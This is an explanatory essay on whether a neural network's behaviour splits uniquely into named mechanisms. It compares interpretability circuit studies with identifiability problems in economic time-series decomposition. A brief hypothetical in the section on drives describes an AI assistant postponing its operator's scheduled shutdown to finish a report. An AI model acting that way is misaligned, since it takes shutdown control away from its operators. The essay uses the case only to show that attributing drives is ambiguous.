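# Can a model's behaviour be uniquely split into separately named mechanisms?

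## What would it mean for a behaviour to have one correct split?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Behavioural testing, by contrast, involves feeding a model inputs and recording the outputs. To explain a behaviour mechanistically, a researcher usually attributes shares of it to different groups of components, names the groups, and presents the list as an account of how the model arrived at its answer. The result is a split, or decomposition, which is a set of parts that together reproduce the observed behaviour. A mechanism is a part of the computation that someone has named and assigned a role in producing the behaviour.

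An engineer who believes that a named mechanism produces deceptive answers may monitor it or try to remove it. Either step is harder to justify if a quite different split explains the same answers equally well. Official statisticians have long faced a similar difficulty when they divide a monthly economic figure into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.

### How a language model computes

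A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to the numbers in that list, one layer after another. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head working on the last word of a sentence can bring in a name from the beginning. Multi-layer perceptrons treat each position separately and pass its list through a set of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, which in the original design replaces any negative value with zero. The weights in those sums are fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the values the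 components produce, differ from one prompt to the next.

Because every layer adds, the stream after three layers is a plain sum:

h₃ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃

Here h₀ is the starting list, each A is the output of one layer's attention heads, and each M is the output of that layer's perceptron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additivity as one of the main reasons this design suits mechanistic analysis. The sum is a correct split in a limited sense, since anyone who has the weights will compute the same seven terms. But the terms follow the designer's division of the model into parts, and nothing guarantees that each part does one job. The terms also depend on each other. The heads in layer 3 work on a stream that already contains M₁, so deleting M₁ changes A₃ as well. The components' effects on the final answer therefore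 need not add up, even though their outputs add up exactly.

### Circuits, features and drives

A model given the words "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed the bag to" will probably continue with "Anna". To find out how the model does this, a researcher can draw its whole computation as a diagram, with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and arrows that is said to produce a given behaviour. In this example, the circuit might contain some attention heads that detect the repeated name, some that suppress it, and some that copy the remaining name.

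Barez and colleagues describe two ways of looking for circuits. Some researchers collect many prompts that exercise one ability and seek the smallest set of components that still performs well on them. Others trace the computation behind a single answer to a single prompt. Either way, a claim about "the circuit" for a behaviour covers only the prompts researchers used to look for it.

A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that is taken to stand for one concept. Because some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts (researchers dispute how common these are), much of the field looks for features in directions rather than single neurons. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each activation, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature for the colour blue would score high wherever the text concerns something blue, and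 adding more of it to the network's activity would tilt the output towards blue things. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict its concept and to make a causal difference. Many researchers extract features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

Even a feature that meets both requirements may be only one of several that represent the same thing. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not make it the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

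A drive is a goal or disposition named as the cause of a model's conduct. Suppose an AI assistant is told that an operator will shut it down at five o'clock, and it postpones the shutdown to finish a report. One observer calls this self-preservation, while another calls it persistence with the assigned task. Both infer the drive from the conduct, usually without examining the model's internals.

### Ablation, patching and interchange

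Researchers with access to a model's internals can experiment on its components. In an ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input, and then checks whether the behaviour persists. In patching, the researcher overwrites a component's activity with its activity on a chosen other input. For example, the correct continuation of the sentence about the bag is "Anna", but in a second version where Anna does the handing, it is "Tom". If copying one head's activity from the second run into the first changes the answer from "Anna" to "Tom", that head evidently carries information about which name appeared twice.

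An interchange intervention goes further by testing a proposed algorithm. The researcher guesses which intermediate values the network computes and where it holds them. They then swap one of these values between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree, so a score of 1 means they always agree.

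For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. The main input is 1, 2, 3 and the other input is 4, 4, 1. If the other input's subtotal, 8, replaces the subtotal in the main calculation, the algorithm outputs 8 + 3 = 11. The researcher runs the network on the main input, overwrites the neurons thought to hold the subtotal with their activity on the other input, and checks whether the network also outputs 11.

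Suppose the network is as simple as possible, with three neurons that hold the three numbers and an output neuron that adds them all in one step. Overwriting the first two neurons with 4 and 4 gives 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, as predicted. But a competing algorithm, which adds the last two numbers first, also predicts the output correctly. Its subtotal on the other input is 4 + 1 = 5, so it predicts 1 + 5 = 6, and overwriting the last two neurons with 4 and 1 gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Both algorithms would score 1 on every possible pair of inputs, even though the network never computes either subtotal.

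### Harmless plurality and rival splits

One behaviour can have several good explanations that differ in detail. For the bag sentence, we can say that the model gives the name that occurs only once, or we can list the heads involved. These descriptions are compatible, so we don't have to choose between them.

Explanations that differ at the same level of detail are the troublesome cases. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) isolates them by fixing the behaviour to explain and the strategy for simplifying the network. It defines two explanations that share both as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The paper reports many incompatible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

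The two adding algorithms are incompatible by this definition, but both are true if they are read only as ways of bracketing one sum. The claim that the network first works out the sum of the first two numbers and then uses it is about what happens inside the network, and in this network it is false despite the perfect score. Explanations that place an algorithm in different parts of a network may also be compatible. If a network contains two working copies of an algorithm, an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete, and it conflicts with an explanation that mentions the other only if it also claims that the behaviour comes from nowhere else.

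Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. The lack of one is a bigger concern for someone who wants to understand what the model is doing.

### Identifiable and well-posed

Statisticians call the property missing in such cases identifiability. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) develops a theory of it for models with a finite number of parameters. Study notes on the paper, titled *Rothenberg (1971)*, give the definitions. A structure is a set of hypotheses that implies one particular probability distribution for the data. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution, and a structure is identifiable if no other structure is equivalent to it.

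Whether a parameter can be identified does not depend on sample size. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know the parameter if we knew the entire population behind the data. Suppose we can observe only that two numbers sum to 10. They could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, and observing the total a thousand more times would not help. Economists met this problem early in the study of supply and demand. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with noticing in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve that shifting demand had traced out.

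Rothenberg's main theorem is about a local version of the property, which requires only that no nearby structure be equivalent. Under mild conditions, this holds exactly when the information matrix, a table of how sensitively the probability of the data responds to the parameters, is nonsingular. Roughly, this means that every small shift in the parameters must change the probability of the data. The two numbers fail this test because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it.

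An extra assumption can restore uniqueness. If we assume that the two numbers are equal, they must be 5 and 5. Lewbel insists that identification "always requires a model", even in an experiment, and a model in this sense includes every such assumption. But the assumption may be wrong. If the true numbers are 3 and 7, the answer "5 and 5" is unique but false. In *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) distinguish uniqueness from correspondence to reality and from interpretability, and warn that a correctly identified model need not match the underlying structure.

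Some quantities can be determined even without a stipulation. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the dictionary entry *identification*, call a quantity identifiable if all equivalent structures give it the same value. For example, the average of the two numbers is 5 whichever pair is right. The common part of the admissible splits is everything they agree on in this way.

Méloux and colleagues apply the term to neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Unlike economists, who cannot see the structure behind their data, interpretability researchers can have access to every weight, but they still have to decide which simplified account of those weights to accept.

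Uniqueness is also one of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's three conditions for a well-posed problem. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Well-posed problem*, a solution must exist for any data, it must be unique, and it must be stable, meaning that for any chosen tolerance, small enough changes in the data keep the solution within that tolerance.

A unique solution can still be very sensitive to small changes in the data. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the single solution x = 1, y = 1. If the last figure changes to 2.002, the single solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. This system still passes Hadamard's test, because small enough errors in the data would keep the solution close to the original, but measurements good to one part in a thousand are not accurate enough. Lewbel's example of estimating a probability density fails the test outright. The data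 determine the density in principle, but tiny errors in the data can produce enormous errors in the estimate. Statisticians then smooth the estimate, accepting some bias in exchange for stability.

The sections below cover uniqueness, then rules for choosing when several splits remain, and then stability. Stability is a separate question because a rule can pick exactly one split from the current data and a very different one once new data is added.

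### The jobs series

Statisticians commonly write a monthly count of people in work as the sum of three parts (or as their product, which logarithms turn into a sum). The trend is the slow rise over the years as the population grows. The seasonal part is the pattern that repeats every year, such as shops hiring in December and letting people go in January. The irregular part is whatever is unpredictable, such as the effect of a strike or a snowstorm. The statistics office counts only the total and has to estimate the parts. If employment rises by 200,000 in December and the office estimates the usual seasonal rise at 180,000, the seasonally adjusted figure is a gain of 20,000. If the office had estimated the seasonal rise at 210,000, the same count would have given a loss of 10,000.

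The comparison with neural networks is useful because in both cases people observe the whole, infer the parts, name them and act on them. A central bank may respond to the adjusted jobs figure much as a developer may respond to a report that a model contains a mechanism for deception.

Two limits of this comparison matter throughout. First, an interpretability researcher can delete a component from a network and run the same prompt again, but a statistician cannot rerun last December without Christmas. Second, statisticians start from an agreed form, in which the trend, seasonal and irregular parts add up to the count, and subtracting the seasonal part leaves the other two unchanged. A network's behaviour may have no such form. The network's residual stream is a sum, but deleting one term changes the later ones, and researchers have not agreed on what the parts of a behaviour should be or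 how they should combine.

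## Why can the same economic series be split in many ways?

An economic series can be split into a trend, a seasonal part and an irregular part in many ways, because any trend and any seasonal pattern will fit if the irregular part makes up the difference. Statisticians therefore also assume that the trend wanders without returning to a fixed level, the seasonal part roughly repeats each year, and the irregular part is white noise, a series of uncorrelated random values with constant variance. They usually also assume that the parts are uncorrelated with each other. In *Why Are Trend Cycle Decompositions of Alternative Models So Different?*, Iwata and Li (2011) take the view that restrictions of this kind define the components.

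Even with all these restrictions, a range of splits remains. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how wide that range is, using the formulas Findley and McElroy (2018) give in *Background and Perspectives for ARIMA Model-Based Seasonal Adjustment*. The calculation requires the spectrum.

### Variance by frequency

We can think of a series that fluctuates around a constant mean as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Its spectrum shows how much of the variance comes from waves of each frequency. In monthly data, a frequency of 1/12 means one cycle per year, and the highest frequency we can detect is 1/2, a wave that goes up one month and down the next.

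To compute the spectrum, a statistician starts from the autocovariances, which measure how far values a given number of months apart move together. Write γ₀ for the variance, γ₁ for the covariance between neighbouring months, γ₂ for the covariance between months two apart, and so on. The spectrum at frequency λ is

g(λ) = γ₀ + 2γ₁ cos(2πλ) + 2γ₂ cos(4πλ) + …

Twice the area under this curve between 0 and 1/2 equals the variance of the series. The curve is never negative, because no wave can contribute a negative amount of variance. White noise has no covariance between different months, so only the γ₀ term is left and the spectrum is flat.

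Suppose a series is the sum of two parts, x and y, that are uncorrelated at every distance in time. If we multiply the sum's value in one month by its value k months earlier, the product has four terms: x times x, y times y, and two cross terms. The cross terms are zero on average, so for every k the autocovariance of the sum is the autocovariance of x plus that of y. Since the spectrum adds up autocovariances with fixed weights, the spectrum of the sum is the sum of the two spectra.

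Conversely, if we can write the spectrum of a series as the sum of two curves that never go below zero, then as far as variances and covariances are concerned, we can treat the series as the sum of two uncorrelated parts with those spectra. We can usually divide the spectrum in more than one way, and each way gives a different split of the series.

### Trend plus noise, worked in full

Take a series Z with no seasonal pattern, whose monthly change is

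Z(t) − Z(t−1) = a(t) − θ a(t−1)

Here a is white noise with variance 1, and θ is a fixed number between −1 and 1. If θ is 0.5, half of each month's shock disappears the following month and the other half stays in the series permanently. It is natural to read such a series as a lasting trend plus passing noise, and to ask how much of it is noise.

Let n be the variance of the noise. It is easiest to work with monthly changes, since the level of the series wanders and has no fixed variance. The changes have variance 1 + θ² and a covariance of −θ between neighbouring months, so their spectrum is

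1 + θ² − 2θ cos(2πλ)

White noise in the level adds this month's noise to the change and subtracts last month's. That contribution has variance 2n and a covariance of −n between neighbouring months, which gives it the spectrum

2n − 2n cos(2πλ)

The trend gets whatever remains after subtraction:

(1 + θ² − 2n) + 2(n − θ) cos(2πλ)

This remainder must not be negative at any frequency. It is linear in the cosine, so we only need to check the cosine's two extremes. At frequency 0 the cosine is 1 and the remainder is (1 − θ)², which is never negative. At frequency 1/2 the cosine is −1 and the remainder is (1 + θ)² − 4n. The noise variance n can therefore be anything from 0 to (1 + θ)²/4.

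For θ = 0.5 the upper limit is 0.5625. These are four of the infinitely many admissible splits:

| Variance of the noise | Variance of the trend's monthly change | Correlation between neighbouring trend changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the trend is the series itself. In the third, the trend is a random walk, meaning that each of its steps is independent of the last. The usual structural model gives this split. In a structural model, the statistician writes down a simple model for each part of the series and fits their sum to the data. One widely used convention is to choose the split in the last row, which has the smoothest trend and the most noise.

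In every row, the trend and noise add up to a series whose monthly changes have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of −0.5 between neighbouring changes. If the shocks are normally distributed, those figures determine the probability of every possible data set, so all the rows fit any data equally well. They are therefore observationally equivalent in Rothenberg's sense.

The choice of split changes the figures a user sees. The best estimate of the noise in a given month comes from a formula that divides the spectrum of the noise by the spectrum of the series. Because the noise spectrum is a constant, n, the estimate is proportional to n. Suppose the split in the last row puts March 0.9 above trend. The random-walk split then puts March 0.8 above trend, and the split with noise variance 0.25 puts it 0.4 above. That third split therefore treats most of the 0.9 as a lasting rise in the trend.

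Estimation error is a separate problem, which leaves the office uncertain about the parts even after it has adopted one split by fiat. Findley and McElroy show for a simple seasonal model that the error in estimating the parts in the middle years of a series stays the same size however long the series becomes.

### When no split exists

The random-walk trend in the third row has noise variance θ, so it is possible when θ = 0.5 but not when θ is negative.

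Mélard (2015), in *On some remarks about SEATS signal extraction*, analyses a real case of this kind, the monthly interest rate on US certificates of deposit from December 1974 to December 1979. The fitted θ is about −0.5 (Mélard writes the model with the opposite sign), so a surprise rise one month tends to bring a further rise the next. The shocks have variance 0.2332. Splitting the series into a random-walk trend and white noise would require a noise variance of −0.1165, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. But if neighbouring changes in the trend may be correlated, as in the last row of the table, the limit derived above applies, and the noise variance can be anything up to 0.0146. Whether a split exists therefore depends on the shape of trend the analyst will accept.

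With a seasonal part, even the more flexible trend may not be enough. Findley and McElroy take a series observed twice a year, in which the change from the same half of the previous year is

Z(t) − Z(t−2) = a(t) − Θ a(t−2)

They look for a trend, a seasonal part and a white-noise irregular, all uncorrelated. Here it is more convenient to use a version of the spectrum that describes the level of the series directly. It shoots up to infinity at frequency 0, because of the wandering trend, and again at frequency 1/2, which in twice-yearly data is the yearly cycle. Some algebra separates the curve into three pieces:

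- a peak for the trend, (1 − Θ)² / (8 − 8 cos(2πλ))
- a peak for the seasonal part, (1 − Θ)² / (8 + 8 cos(2πλ))
- a constant, Θ

Neither peak ever comes down to zero. The lowest point of each is (1 − Θ)²/16, so under each peak lies a flat layer of that height. A flat layer is white noise, and we may move it to the irregular part. Moving both layers gives the irregular part its largest possible variance:

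Θ + 2(1 − Θ)²/16 = (1 + 6Θ + Θ²)/8

For Θ = 0.5 this total is 0.53, and the analyst can divide that much noise among the three parts in any proportions. For Θ = −0.1 the constant alone is negative, but adding the two layers brings the total to 0.05. For Θ = −0.3 the total is −0.09. The variance of the irregular part is then negative even after all the noise from the other two parts has been moved into it, so no admissible split of this form exists.

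At the boundary, Θ = −3 + 2√2 (about −0.17), the movable noise is zero and the split is unique. Above it there are infinitely many splits, and below it there are none.

A model may fit and forecast a series below the boundary well, even though the series isn't the sum of three uncorrelated parts of the required kind. Findley and McElroy associate such cases with data that move erratically or have strong trend movements. They also note that in the most common seasonal model the estimated Θ is usually positive, and a positive Θ guarantees a split.

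When a split fails, some seasonal adjustment programs replace Θ with the nearest value that allows one. In this example that value is −0.17, which leaves no irregular part. Findley and McElroy advise users to check that the replacement model still fits the data. A similar check makes sense for automatic methods applied to neural networks, because a method that always returns a list of mechanisms may have obtained some of them by first replacing the network's behaviour with one that is easier to split.

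### What every admissible split has in common

Each trend in the table above is the smoothest trend (last row) plus some white noise. The noise comes out of the irregular part, so the total is unchanged. Even a random walk contains removable noise. Maravall and Planas (1996), in *Estimation Error and the Specification of Unobserved Component Models*, show that if the steps of a random walk have variance V, an analyst can remove white noise with variance V/4. In the third row V is 0.25, so the removable noise has variance 0.0625, which is the difference between the third row and the last.

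The pattern holds for seasonal series too. Bell and Pugh (1990), in *Alternative Approaches to the Analysis of Time Series Components*, write every admissible seasonal part as one noise-free seasonal part plus white noise. Maravall and Planas explain that when there are just two parts, the possible splits range from giving all the movable noise to one part to giving it all to the other.

Two analysts who accept the same model and the same form for the parts can therefore disagree only about how to divide a known quantity of patternless noise among those parts, not about long-run movements. In the example with θ = 0.5, the variance of the trend's change over one month is 1.25 in the first row and 0.125 in the last. For the change over ten years, the variances are 31 and 29.9. A comparable result for a neural network would identify what all the adequate circuits for a behaviour share and put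 a limit on how much the rest can vary.

In practice, the noise that can be removed from the seasonal part may be tiny. Bell and Pugh compared the seasonal part in a standard structural model with its noise-free version. In the structural model, any twelve consecutive monthly seasonal effects add up to a random shock, and the removable noise has 1/144 of that shock's variance. One of their series counts, in thousands, American men aged 20 and over employed outside agriculture. The estimated shock variance was 27, so the removable noise has a standard deviation of about 0.43, or about 430 men out of 40 to 50 million. Seasonally adjusted figures from the two splits were virtually identical in the examples they tried.

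But this compares only two splits, and both give the seasonal part little or no noise. Bell and Pugh themselves say that other admissible choices could have important effects. The first two rows of the table support this, since the two popular splits are close together at the top of a range that goes down to zero.

Data can help choose between two models of a series, but a score based on fit can't distinguish two splits of the same fitted model. Bell and Pugh fitted two models to the same employment series and found a seasonal pattern that evolves steadily under one and hardly changes under the other. The model with the evolving pattern scored better by 13.7 points on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Many users already treat a difference of 1 or 2 points as significant.

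### When the parts may move together

The range of splits stays this narrow only if the parts are uncorrelated. That assumption is convenient, but an economy offers no particular reason for it. (It would be harder still to defend for the interdependent layers of a neural network.)

Return to the series with θ = 0.5 and insist on a random-walk trend, but let the trend shock and the noise in the same month be correlated. The variance of the monthly change and the covariance between neighbouring changes give two equations:

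trend variance + 2 × noise variance + 2 × covariance = 1.25

noise variance + covariance = 0.5

There are three unknowns. Subtracting twice the second equation from the first shows that the trend variance must be 0.25, but this does not determine the noise variance. The noise variance is 0.25 if the correlation between the two kinds of shock is +1, 0.5 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if the correlation is −1. The earlier limit of 0.5625 no longer applies.

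A long dispute over US output depended on this assumption. Macroeconomists divide gross domestic product (GDP), which statistical offices have usually adjusted for the seasons, into a trend and a cycle, meaning any temporary departure from the trend. If most of the movement in GDP comes from the trend, recessions largely reflect lasting changes in what the economy can produce, such as changes in productivity. If most of it comes from the cycle, recessions are largely temporary shortfalls that a central bank might hope to offset.

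Two popular methods gave opposite answers. The unobserved-components method assumes that the trend is a random walk with constant average growth, that the cycle depends on its own recent values, and that shocks to the trend are uncorrelated with shocks to the cycle. The Beveridge–Nelson method starts with a general forecasting model of GDP and defines the trend as the long-run forecast minus the average growth expected up to then. If this quarter's news raises the forecast for the distant future by 1 per cent, the trend rises by 1 per cent. This method makes no assumption about how the underlying shocks are correlated.

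Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2003), in *Why Are the Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Components Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, traced the whole difference to the assumption of zero correlation. Their key observation is that a sufficiently rich cycle makes the correlation estimable. If the cycle depends on its own last two values, the data supply a third equation, enough for three unknowns. The draft that Morley and colleagues circulated in 2001 reports these estimates for quarterly GDP from 1947 to mid-1998:

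| | Correlation fixed at zero | Correlation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trend and cycle shocks | 0 | −0.91 |
| Standard deviation of the quarterly trend shock | 0.69% | 1.24% |
| Length of the cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Log-likelihood (higher means a better fit) | −286.6 | −284.7 |

When the correlation is fixed at zero, the trend is smooth and the cycle is large, typically about 3 per cent of output. The cycle matches the National Bureau of Economic Research's recession dates reasonably well and puts the American economy below trend throughout the 1990s. If the correlation is estimated instead, the trend accounts for most of the movement in output, and the cycle is small and noisy, staying within about 2 per cent of trend. This second split is essentially identical to the Beveridge–Nelson one.

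A strong negative correlation between shocks to the trend and shocks to the cycle has an economic interpretation. Morley and colleagues give the example of the invention of the Internet, which immediately raises the long-run path of output. Actual output takes time to catch up, so it is below trend in the meantime. The positive shock to the trend therefore comes with a negative shock to the cycle.

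The data reject zero correlation only narrowly. The likelihood-ratio test has a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional 5 per cent threshold, and the confidence interval for the correlation is fairly wide. The draft calls the rejection strong, but this is rather little evidence for a conclusion about half a century of recessions.

This also differs from the non-uniqueness in the θ = 0.5 example, where all the splits fit equally well. Morley and colleagues prove that if the trend is a random walk and the forecasting model is given, the best estimate of today's trend from the data so far is the same whatever the correlation. Fixing the correlation at zero made a difference because it restricted which forecasting models the method could fit. The two columns of the table therefore describe models with slightly different predictions, so evidence can in principle distinguish between them.

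So far it has not done so. Perron and Wada (2009), in *Let's take a break*, argued that the small, noisy cycles were artefacts of ignoring a slowdown in growth around 1973. They found that if the trend's slope can change at that point, all the methods produce the same cycle, which is large and fits the recession dates. The trend is then close to two straight lines joined at a bend.

*A Bayesian Model Comparison for Trend-Cycle Decompositions of Output* (Chan and Grant, 2015) then compared the rival models by how probable each one made the GDP figures. Models with correlated shocks did best, ahead of those with straight-line trends. The best model did have a change of slope, but it came in 2007, when trend growth fell from about 3.4 to 1.5 per cent a year. In that model, as in the 2003 paper, shocks to the trend explain more of the variation in output than shocks to the cycle do.

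Even the same model and data can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Trend-Cycle Decompositions of Real GDP Revisited*, Kim and Kim (2020) took Perron and Wada's model and sample, changed only the estimation method from maximum likelihood to Bayesian, and found that lasting shocks do move the trend, contrary to Perron and Wada's conclusion. They attributed much of the difference to the "pile-up problem", the tendency of maximum likelihood to push an estimate to the edge of its permitted range. Perron and Wada's preferred model had a trend-shock variance of exactly zero, which makes the trend a straight line apart from any bend the analyst has allowed. Kim and Kim call the matter an "unsolved puzzle" in their subtitle.

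Even a precise estimate of the correlation would not show what causes it. *Trend-Cycle Decomposition*, a working paper from 2013, points out that a negative correlation could arise either because shocks to the trend also affect the cycle, as in the Internet example, or because shocks to the cycle have a lasting effect on the trend. The unrestricted model that Morley and colleagues fitted is compatible with both explanations. To tell them apart, an economist has to add a restriction on which shocks affect which part.

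## How many circuits reproduce the same behaviour?

For a simple economic series, algebra gives the whole range of admissible splits. Nobody has such a formula for neural networks, but if a network is small enough, a computer can try every possible circuit and count those that reproduce the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues did this with networks trained on logical functions.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

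One of the networks computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are only four possible input pairs, so it is easy to check whether a circuit always gives the right answer.

Méloux and colleagues tried both common interpretability strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They searched exhaustively for parts of the network that reproduce XOR, a function with four possible inputs, perfectly on their own. They then worked out which logical operations, such as AND or OR, the neurons in each circuit could be performing. The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

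One reason so many interpretations are possible is that a neuron may never receive the inputs on which two operations differ. For example, OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1. If two neurons are never active together, we can interpret a third neuron that combines their outputs as computing either OR or XOR.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Alternatively, it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and return 1 if either holds. The researcher then uses interchange interventions to look for neurons that hold the algorithm's intermediate values. With two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 minimal mappings, which match an algorithm's values to neurons without including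 any unnecessary neurons.

These totals do not show how different the explanations are, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. The trends are more informative: the totals grow steeply with the size of the network and fall when it has to learn several tasks, probably because it then has fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits.

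*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines the conditions that produce equivalent circuits, again in small networks trained on logical functions. Networks with larger hidden layers had significantly more of them. Two training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. One penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and the other pushes the network's weight vectors to be perpendicular to each other. Neither looks like a reliable way to train networks that have just one circuit per task.

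As the task became simpler, the networks came to use a single causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits increased. The number of circuits is therefore a poor guide to the number of causal pathways a network uses.

### Circuits that avoid each other

Nobody can test every possible circuit in a language model. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has about 32,500 connections between its components, and a circuit can include or exclude each one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible.

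Their main task consists of sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the bag. A circuit gets a sentence right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers leave the model's weights alone and attach an adjustable switch to every connection. A connection that is switched off passes on zero. An optimiser then sets the switches so that the few connections left on can do the task and the others cannot do it without them. For each later circuit, the researchers also add a penalty for reusing connections from earlier ones.

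Two circuits found in this way have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both answer every sentence correctly. They share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points also found circuits that made no errors, and these overlapped by 18.5 per cent. On eight other tasks, most of them about grammar, the search with the penalty found pairs that overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every circuit scored at least 91 per cent.

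The circuits differ more in their wiring than in their components. The two circuits for the naming task share 64 per cent of the components that appear in either. That is only 10 percentage points more than chance, because each circuit uses about 70 per cent of all the components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 54 per cent.

Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2, which stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because they are all active in normal operation and each supports the task independently.

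The reported figures cast doubt on whether the two circuits are independent. Deleting the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46 per cent. An independent second mechanism would have kept the model working. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

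The range of circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare two standards. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6 per cent when they only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Three connections

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search until they had 20 circuits for the naming task, with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. As the circuits accumulated, they had less and less in common:

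| Circuits found | Connections in all of them | Connections in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

All 20 circuits share 11 connections, which alone are enough to get more than 90 per cent of the sentences right. This overlap is clearly not due to chance, since even three random selections of this size would share less than one connection on average. Chen and colleagues, however, take the shrinking middle column as evidence against a common core.

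An exhaustive search within the 11 found three connections that score 86.7 per cent. They form a chain from the input to the first layer's perceptron, then to an attention head in the second-last layer, and then to the output.

Deleting any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy above 99 per cent, but deleting any two reduces it to about 31 per cent, well below guessing. If the connections only formed a chain, one deletion should already break it and a second should make no difference. They must therefore have other functions in the full model as well.

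It is less clear whether the model can do without all three connections. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent. They then split the sentences into two types by the order of the names and searched each type separately. This time they found sparse, accurate circuits for both types without the three connections. They conclude that the core looks essential only because the task combines both types.

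A simpler explanation is that the circuits that avoid the core may be solving an easier problem. In one type of sentence, the answer is always the name that comes first, and in the other it is always the name that comes second. A circuit for a single type can therefore get a perfect score by always outputting the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated.

### A counting argument

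Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits to reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to an answer's score, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. Five connections can be chosen from ten in 252 ways, and if each connection contributes between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 5. If we divide that range into 50 intervals of width 0.1, at least one interval must contain six or more of the totals, so some different circuits have nearly the same effect.

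A language model offers far more choices. If enough of them have totals in the same interval, some pairs will have few connections in common. The small difference between their totals does not change the model's answer as long as the right answer scores far enough above the others.

This counting argument makes it plausible that a model has many different circuits for a task, but does not prove it. Two circuits match only if their scores fall in the same interval on every test sentence, so each extra sentence multiplies the number of possible combinations of intervals. There are about 10¹⁹³⁸ ways to choose 1,000 connections out of 32,500. With 100 intervals per sentence, 1,000 sentences give 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. Two matching circuits may also both be bad at the task. The theorem rules this out only by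 assuming that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's.

### Different circuits, one computation?

Two circuits that have few connections in common may still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common its words were.

In the copying task, the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixes the bands. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family built for research. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in all. Their search method removes a connection if doing so hardly changes the model's output.

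Most of the variation between circuits has nothing to do with word frequency and appears whenever the researchers repeat the search on a fresh sample. Circuits from the same frequency band overlap only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap is 38.5 per cent within a band and 36.6 per cent between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also bigger than those for common words, so the circuits can look more specialised than they are.

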